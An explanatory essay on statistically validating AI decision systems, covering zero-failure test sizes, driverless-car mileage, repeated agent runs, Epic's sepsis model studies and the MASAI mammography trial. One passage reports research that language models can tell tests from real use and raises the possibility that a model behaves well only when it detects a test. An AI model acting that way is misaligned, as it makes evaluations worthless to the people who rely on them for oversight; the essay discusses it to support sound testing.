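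| Claimed error rate (95% confidence) | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

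Only cases in which the error could occur count towards n. The office most wants to avoid missing new medical evidence, so it needs letters that contain some. If one letter in ten contains new medical evidence, caseworkers would have to read about 2,990 letters to find 299 that do. At 15 minutes a letter, they would spend about 750 hours establishing the right answers. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 would take about ten times as long.

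### When the test finds errors

One error in 2,995 cases raises the upper bound from 0.10% to 0.16%. An office that wants to allow for some errors and still claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 needs a larger test:

| Errors allowed | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4,742 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | about 10,510 |
| 10 | about 16,960 |

The office has to choose its row before testing starts. If it finds one error in 2,995 letters and then extends the test to 4,742, the model gets a second chance to pass. With that second chance, a model with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before any runs begin.

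The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval gives an exact range for the error rate, whatever the number of errors in the test. If a model makes k errors, the upper limit is the error rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of making k or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of making k or more. For 50 errors in 1,000 letters, the interval runs from 3.7% to 6.5%. Halving its width would take about four times as many letters.

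### A separate claim for each group

An office that wants to claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of 20 groups of claimants needs 2,995 cases from each group, or 59,900 in total. If it spreads a single sample of 2,995 evenly over the groups, each group gets about 150 cases. Even with no errors, the upper bound on each group's error rate is about 1 in 50. The overall rate could be just under 1 in 1,000 while one group's rate was nearly 1 in 50.

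A random sample must be large to include enough cases from a small group. If a group sends 1% of the letters, the office has to draw about 300,000 letters to get 2,995 from that group. Each of the 20 claims also has a 5% risk of being wrong. To keep the risk of any false claim to 5%, the office needs 5,989 error-free cases per group, or 119,780 in all.

Statisticians can reduce the number of test cases needed with a hierarchical model, which assumes that the groups' error rates come from a common distribution, so results for one group help estimate the error rates of the others. This works well when the groups differ only mildly. But it pulls the estimate for a small group towards the average, so it could understate an unusually high error rate, such as the chest X-ray model's rate for patients with an untreated collapsed lung.

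### Which cases to test and who marks them

The test set must contain each kind of case in the same proportion as in use. Engineers call these proportions the operational profile. If the letter-reading model is wrong on 1% of English letters and 40% of Spanish ones, its overall error rate is about 5% when a tenth of the letters are in Spanish, but 20.5% when half are. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a program's reliability varies with its environment, and that testers had no way to predict it for one environment from measurements in another. The office can recalculate the overall error rate if only the share of Spanish letters changes, but not if the letters differ in some way that nobody has measured.

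The zero-failure rule also assumes that cases are independent. If 3,000 letters come from 300 claimants, and the model gets each person's ten letters either all right or all wrong, the test effectively contains 300 cases. An error-free result then supports an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, not 0.1%.

Errors can also cluster in time, for example when a scanner develops a fault. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this with a second unknown, the chance that an error is followed by another on the next case. If that chance is 90%, errors come in runs of ten on average, with long error-free stretches between them. A system that errs on 1 in 1,000 cases overall would then get through 2,995 cases without an error about 74% of the time, compared with 5% if the cases were independent.

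The reference labels can be wrong too. If 1% of them are, a perfect model will appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000 cases. Wrong labels are more dangerous when they hide the model's errors. If the caseworkers who mark the test overlook half of the evidence that the model misses, an error-free result on 2,995 relevant letters supports a bound of 0.2%, twice what the office thinks. Marking more letters in the same way would tighten the bound, but it would still be twice the office's figure.

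### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Observing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

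Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. Even if this trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first, so each later improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

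For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. It therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing.

Most decision models need far less extreme error-rate claims, and the benefits office can run thousands of archived letters through its model much faster than new ones arrive. Butler and Finelli say that fast testing can help systems that receive inputs rarely, but they note that deciding whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it. At the benefits office, caseworkers would do this checking, and it would take up most of the effort of testing.

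### What driverless cars have shown so far

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless fleet does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were any safer.

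*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the zero-failure rule, but it matters for large improvements. For cars that are 80% safer, Kalra and Paddock's simplest formula gives about 78 million miles, fewer than the 275 million needed even with a perfect record.

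Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so at that pace the fleet passed 275 million in July. Yet the company says it does not have enough miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths in the places where it operates.

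The 275 million miles would be enough only if no deaths were counted, and that depends on how failure is defined. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports an August crash in Dallas in which, according to police, a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. Counting one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

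Claims about more common outcomes need far fewer miles. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The evidence for single cities is weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo had no such crashes in 8.6 million miles, which it lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same result.

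The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Other companies couldn't be studied this way because they don't publish their mileage.

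A New York report put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers, according to Changing Lanes, a newsletter that disputes the result. The newsletter also says that one incident made up a third of the statistical case. If that means the rate rests on three crashes, the exact interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, even treating the ride-hail rate as known, so the data would be compatible with Waymo being much safer or much more dangerous than these drivers.

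### Ways to need fewer cases

Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of test cases needed. A standard Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution, meaning the plausibility of every possible error rate before the test, but testers rarely have grounds for one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the tester specifies only a partial belief and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

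Suppose the office is already confident, with probability θ, that the error rate is at most ε = 1 in 10,000. It wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below p = 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the optimistic part of the belief at exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n error-free cases, the probability that the rate is below p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

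| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

At 50%, the office needs more cases than under the zero-failure rule, but it also gets a probability that the claim is true, which is a stronger kind of statement. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that the method could make testing driverless cars feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

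That confidence is hard to justify. If a developer's last ten products all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. The formula assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. Underspecification makes the assumption especially doubtful for trained models. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the work on yes-or-no classifiers as preliminary.

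Simulation makes it easier to test a system on rare events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its system avoided all of the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Estimating an error rate from such results requires assuming that the simulator reproduces everything that affects the system and that the scenarios represent those it will meet in use. Reconstructions of human crashes leave out situations that people handle safely but the system might not.

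Testers can also deliberately sample rare, difficult cases and then weight the results by how often those cases occur. Suppose the office believes that all the model's errors fall in a known 2% of letters. To show an overall error rate below 1 in 1,000, it only has to show a rate below 5% in that group, which takes 59 error-free letters instead of 2,995. This smaller sample is enough only if the other 98% of letters are free of errors. A safer design samples both groups and uses most of the extra cases to measure the difficult one.

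Staged release lets testing continue during use while limiting the harm from early errors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes a version called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage depends on a conservative estimate of the chance of no failure in the next period. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a model that has handled 10,000 letters without an error a 91% chance of handling the next 1,000 without one, but only a 50% chance for the next 10,000. The office would have to assume that later letters resemble earlier ones. It would also have to keep checking a sample, because a claimant may never learn that the model missed her evidence.

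### What an update does to the count

These figures describe one fixed version of the model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, so a long failure-free record before a change is weak evidence of the program's reliability afterwards, unless there is reason to think the change did no harm. It is harder to argue that retraining did no harm than that a small correction to ordinary software did none, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour throughout.

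Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases, because splitting them would reduce the statistical power of its comparisons. The combined data show the average effect of the service so far, but the latest release could be better or worse than that average. Waymo evaluates each new release separately before using it.

Some recent Bayesian work applies evidence about the old version to the new one, assuming that the change was an improvement. An office can test part of this assumption by running both versions on the same new sample, without marking any letters. The new error rate can't exceed the old one by more than the share of letters on which the versions disagree. If they agree on all 2,995 letters in a random sample, the office can be 95% confident that the update added less than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate.

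Retrained models seldom agree that closely, and the HALDETECT models did not. But to find out whether the update raised or lowered the error rate on that sample, the office would have to mark only the letters on which the two versions disagree.

### Repeated runs of language-model agents

Because an agent's results vary from run to run, testers repeat each task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 10 to 50 runs as typical and requires success on every run for safety-critical tasks. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) recommends 50 runs without a failure for high-risk tests, such as those involving personal data, but the study did not evaluate this recommendation. Fifty runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on that task is below about 5.8%. An agent with a 1% failure rate would have a 61% chance of passing all 50 runs.

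*AgentAssay* (2026) uses confidence intervals to return one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. In one example, the required success rate is 85% but the lower limit of the interval is 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The inconclusive verdict avoids passing an agent just because the test was too small to expose its failures. Comparing two agents also takes repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36.

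More runs of the same tasks don't show how an agent will handle new ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats attempts, tasks and scenarios as separate sources of uncertainty. A test that runs each of 60 tasks 50 times has 3,000 runs but covers only 60 tasks. An agent that succeeds in every run could still regularly fail on nearly 5% of the tasks it is given, even if the 60 were a random sample of them.

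*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) runs an agent several times on each question and takes the most frequent answer. It then applies conformal prediction to questions with known answers to calculate a guaranteed success rate for answers chosen this way. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average over questions from the same source.

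The same arithmetic applies to dangerous tasks, which testers hope an agent will fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies bounds on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. If an agent fails all 50 independent attempts in a test, its chance of success on one attempt is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. But its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts could still be as high as 70%.

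## Testing the system where it will be used

Even a large test on another agency's letters wouldn't tell the benefits office how often the model will be wrong on its own post, or what caseworkers will do with the answers. The office has to test the system where it will use it. Medical researchers have developed most of the methods for this, and the work falls into five stages:

| Stage | Question it answers | What it can't show |
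|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the model and the claim | What exactly would count as working? | Whether the model works |
| 2. External validation: run the finished model on past cases from a place, time or population that played no part in its development | How often is it wrong on cases like ours? | Whether live data are as complete, and how staff will respond |
| 3. Silent trial: run the model on live cases and record its outputs without showing them to the people who decide | Does it work on today's cases, and how many alarms would staff get? | Whether the alarms improve any decision |
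| 4. Prospective test with the people who will use it, ideally randomised | Do people do better with the system than without it? | Effects in other places, with other versions, or on outcomes nobody measured |
| 5. Monitoring and retesting | Does it still work? | Errors that nobody looks for |

In the first stage, before anyone sees the results, the office must write down the model's version, its threshold, the outcome it predicts, the cases it covers and the result that would count as failure.

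The second stage takes fairly little work, since the outcomes of past cases are already on file. But stored records can be tidier than live ones. A blood result may carry the time of the sample even though it reached the ward two hours later, so a test on the stored record would give the model information it could not have had at the time. A silent trial exposes mistakes of this kind. It also leaves the patients' care unchanged, so the model can't influence the outcomes that researchers use to judge it.

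### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on. In 2021 researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the model.

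*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63, meaning that the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than one who didn't 63% of the time. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

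The hospital's threshold was a score of 6, which lay within the range Epic suggested. The published counts give these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and its alerts were right 12% of the time. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reports that finding one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours would have taken 109 evaluations if staff examined patients again at every alert.

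Some press coverage overstated the model's performance. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reported that it identifies people at risk 63% of the time. The 63% is the model's AUC, not its sensitivity, which was 33%.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, while ordinary doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold with fewer false alarms.

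A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would miss at least as many cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. It would not change the AUC, because the AUC summarises the ranking across all thresholds.

The company also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. But about 40% of the 1,709 sepsis patients it failed to flag, roughly 680 people, did not get antibiotics in time either. The model therefore flagged 183 of about 870 late-treated patients, or 21%. It flagged 18% of all hospitalisations. Flagging the same share at random would have caught about 157 of the late-treated patients, so on these figures the model added very little where doctors most needed help.

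Epic's point about definitions was stronger. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used criteria closer to those of American public health agencies. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but it measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

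The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could perform well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspected an infection, which is another case of leakage. A second Michigan study tested this, and the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reports that the AUC could reach 0.87, but fell to 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than chance, for scores from before the first sign of treatment.

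Epic also objected to descriptions of the model as secret and said that customers could see the full formula and its inputs. Even if they could, hospitals could not have learned from the formula alone how many patients the model would miss.

### Results from other hospitals

A model's results at one hospital don't establish how well it will work at another. Published AUCs for the first version of the Epic sepsis model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Researchers examined more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals to find out why performance varied. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from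 other problems in people who are already very ill, in which case the model is least reliable in the hospitals where sepsis is most common.

The strongest evidence in Epic's favour is a randomised study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Its emergency department gave some patients standard care and others care in which staff also saw the sepsis warning. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, a nursing director at the company said that patients whose staff saw the warning received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, had shorter stays and lived longer. MetroHealth ended the trial early and turned the warnings on for everyone.

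This is compatible with the Michigan results. MetroHealth had already validated the model on its own patients, and pharmacists and doctors responded to each warning together. A model that is mediocre at ranking patients by risk can still help if a good team acts on its warnings, and the team may account for much of the benefit. Trials that stop early because of good results also tend to overstate the benefit. Epic cited another study, of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, that linked the system to 4% lower sepsis mortality. Healthcare Innovation describes this only as an association, so other changes in care could explain it.

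### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first version's weighted sum. Each hospital can adjust it to its own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems just after the new version went live. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

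| Health system | Threshold | AUC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases with no usable score | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The new version is more opaque than the old one, but it did better on every measure at every site. The old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its alerts were right 7% to 14% of the time. The new version still did fairly well on scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

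The thresholds matter most to a hospital about to switch the model on. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer cases than it did at 14, and the software would not have warned it. MetroHealth had the best AUC but not the most accurate alerts, because it had the lowest rate of sepsis.

The last two columns concern a limit on the valid domain. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases there, or about 42% of all cases. A hospital could narrow the gap between these two figures by running blood tests faster, without changing the model.

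The measured AUC also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. At Emory, it was 0.90 when each patient was counted once and 0.76 when every score during the stay was counted separately. The *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* preprint reports a wider gap at Tufts, 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by score. The per-patient figure describes how well the model picks out patients over a whole stay, while the per-score figure is closer to the performance a nurse sees when a single score appears on the screen.

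Staff were already seeing the alerts, which may have affected the study's labels. The study counted sepsis only in patients who received antibiotics and had a laboratory culture taken, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. That could make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

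### A silent trial in Massachusetts

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, avoided that problem by testing the revised model before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023, then ran it on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The software stored a score every 15 minutes without showing it to clinicians.

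The researchers tested the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition used for Medicare's quality reports, 0.89 with the definition most common in research, and 0.85 with the definition used in public health surveillance. A vendor and a hospital could each quote a correct AUC and still disagree about how good the model is, which is why defining the outcome belongs in the first stage.

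With the research definition and a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of its alerts were correct. That is about 42,000 flagged encounters in five and a half months, or 250 a day across the nine hospitals. Managers could see this workload before nurses had to handle it.

The overall AUC of 0.89 also makes the model look better than it is. Two-thirds of the encounters were people who visited the emergency department and went home. Almost none of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the patients who had it. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75.

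### An opaque system in a randomised trial

To find out whether a system leaves patients better off, researchers have to compare care with it and care without it, which a silent trial can't do. The largest such test of an opaque model is probably the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without the model.

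A trial reported by Hernström and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 compared two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a deep-learning program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, two read those with a 10, and the program marked suspicious areas on the riskiest images. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the group that used the program and 262 in the control group, and the group that used the program needed 44% fewer readings.

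The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, because radiologists can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers with the program (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000), a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the standard the researchers had set beforehand, which was to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. They could not show that it reduced interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

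Nobody needed an explanation of any single score to obtain these results, so the trial supports the argument that good testing can justify using an opaque model. But the trial covered only one version of one program, mammography machines from one manufacturer, experienced radiologists and a single round of screening in one part of Sweden. The researchers did not record ethnicity or measure deaths. Also, 68 of the 338 cancers were at a very early stage (compared with 45 in the control group), and some of these might never have harmed the woman.

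Mukundan and colleagues make a related point about trials of language models. A trial can show that doctors finish their paperwork faster with machine-written summaries without showing that the summaries preserve the meaning of the record. Researchers have to measure that separately.

### Testing the person and the model together

The MASAI result describes the radiologists and the program working together, and nobody could have calculated it from separate tests of each. Suppose a model misses the evidence in 5% of relevant letters, and a caseworker alone misses it in 10%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it in only 0.5% of letters. But if caseworkers who see the model's answer accept 80% of its mistakes, both will miss it in 4%.

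Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

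The percentages from this experiment won't apply in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than they would be with good screening software, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The results still suggest that even an expert reviewer may catch fewer than half of a model's mistakes. An institution that relies on human review needs to measure how many mistakes its own reviewers catch.

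When a person uses a good model, errors can also arise before the model answers. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who could consult a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants left out information, the models misinterpreted their messages, and some participants ignored good advice. Newer models may respond with better questions, but a test on complete, well-written cases would not show whether they do.

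Language models create a further difficulty because some can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. The best model told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The experiment did not measure whether the models behaved differently when they recognised a test. But a model that can tell the difference could behave well only when it detects a test, and its test results would then be poor evidence of its behaviour in use.

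A silent trial reduces this risk, because the model receives the same letters in the same form as it would in use. It works less well for agents, because if the office holds back an agent's email to a claimant, no reply arrives and the rest of the trial no longer resembles real work.

### How often anyone runs these tests

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public records of 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Clinical performance studies were reported for just over half of the devices (505), and 24% were recorded as having had none. Only 41 of the reported studies were prospective and 12 were randomised.

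An earlier count found more evidence of validation. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found prospective validation for 148 of 521 authorised devices, randomised trials for 22, and no published clinical validation for 226. The gap between the two counts suggests that they used different criteria to classify studies. A device with no published validation may still have been tested, but a hospital can't rely on results it has no access to.

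Hospitals don't always make up for this by running their own tests. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias.

There is even less evidence on the last of the five stages. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classified 101 studies in a review of models that help factories and computing centres decide which job to run when. It found less direct evidence on detecting when a case lies outside a model's valid domain, on recalibration and on revalidation after a change than on whether schedules are feasible or good. The review selected studies for what they could teach, so it doesn't estimate how common such checks are. In one of the better-documented cases, the data-storage company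 Seagate began with local trials, could adjust how strongly the model guided the scheduling software, and had operators monitor the results before giving the system broader control.

### When the patients or the model change

A model needs retesting when the population it is used on changes, even if its code stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because it was producing spurious alerts after the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients.

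A slow decline in the share of cases a model catches is harder to notice than a sudden flood of alerts. If a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a month and the model catches 60% of them, chance can move the monthly figure by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so a real fall to 55% could go unnoticed for many months.

Monitoring also becomes harder once staff act on the alerts. If a nurse responds to an alert and early treatment stops the infection before it affects the organs, the hospital records no sepsis and the alert counts as a false alarm. More useful alerts will produce more of these apparent errors. A hospital can partly correct for this by having doctors review a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients, instead of relying on the recorded outcome.

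The hospital should decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test, such as a new version of the model, a new laboratory system, a new group of patients or a change in how staff respond. A full randomised trial after every update would be impractical, but a hospital can run the new version on past cases within days, then run it silently alongside the old one for a few weeks.

### A Validity Case for the sepsis model

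Mukundan and colleagues propose a document, the Validity Case, that would bring all this evidence together. In it, an institution states each claim it will act on, gives the evidence for it, limits the use to what the evidence supports and says what happens if the claim fails. Seven questions organise the document. A hospital that wanted to use the revised sepsis model might answer them like this:

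| Question | Answer for the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | An adult whose score reaches the local threshold is more likely than other patients to develop sepsis during this stay, by the research definition. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Only in part. The definition leaves out patients whom nobody treated, so doctors also review a sample of unflagged records. |
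| What could undermine the inference? | The model may be following the doctors' own suspicions. The hospital measures it on scores from before the first test or treatment order. |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | The hospital has run a silent trial on its own patients, with separate results for the emergency department, wards and intensive care. |
| What reliance is justified? | An alert prompts a nurse to examine the patient. It doesn't start antibiotics, and a low score is no reason to skip the usual checks. |
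| Who must answer a challenge? | Epic answers for the general evidence, the hospital for its threshold and local results, and a named assessor for judging whether they are enough. |
| When must reliance change? | After any of the agreed triggers, or if the share of correct alerts or of cases caught falls below a set limit. A named doctor can switch the model off. |

The assessor can reach four findings, and the sepsis model has given grounds for each of them at some point:

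1. The claim has no defensible meaning. Epic described the output as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis", which no study could confirm or refute. The remedy is to restate the claim or withdraw it.
2. The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is too thin. This was the position of a hospital that switched on the first version in 2018 with only the developer's figures. It should have gathered its own evidence, narrowed the use or waited.
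3. The evidence supports a limited use. The revised model could qualify at a hospital with good local results, for the use in the table and nothing wider.
4. The evidence contradicts the claim. Michigan's results put the first version here, at least in that hospital. The required response is to suspend the use, find out how far the problem extends and reconsider past decisions.

The last remedy works better for some decisions than for others. A benefits office can reopen a claim and pay the arrears, but a hospital can't go back and treat a patient it missed in 2019. The hospital can still review the records, tell families what it finds and warn other hospitals that use the same version of the system.

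The proposal sets no accuracy threshold, because the evidence a claim needs depends on how serious the errors are and whether they can be reversed. This leaves much to the assessor's judgment, and Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether assessors would reach consistent findings or whether decisions would improve. They also acknowledge that a completed template gives no assurance on its own. Still, its third question would have required a buyer in 2018 to ask whether the model was predicting sepsis or reflecting doctors' own suspicions, a question that took six years to answer.

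### What local testing costs

Testing before use can harm patients by delaying a system that would help them. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year and 100 of them die. If the link is causal and the model would get every patient treated an hour sooner, it would save about four lives a year, so a six-month silent trial would mean about two preventable deaths. This is close to the most deaths the delay could cause under these assumptions, since the model misses many patients and doctors are already treating others.

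Skipping the trial has drawbacks too. At Mass General Brigham, spending five minutes checking each of the 42,000 flagged encounters would have taken 3,500 hours, nearly nine-tenths of it on patients without sepsis. Nurses who learn that most alerts are false may also respond more slowly to the correct ones. A hospital can't judge whether the model is worth these drawbacks until it knows how many cases the model would catch that staff would otherwise miss.

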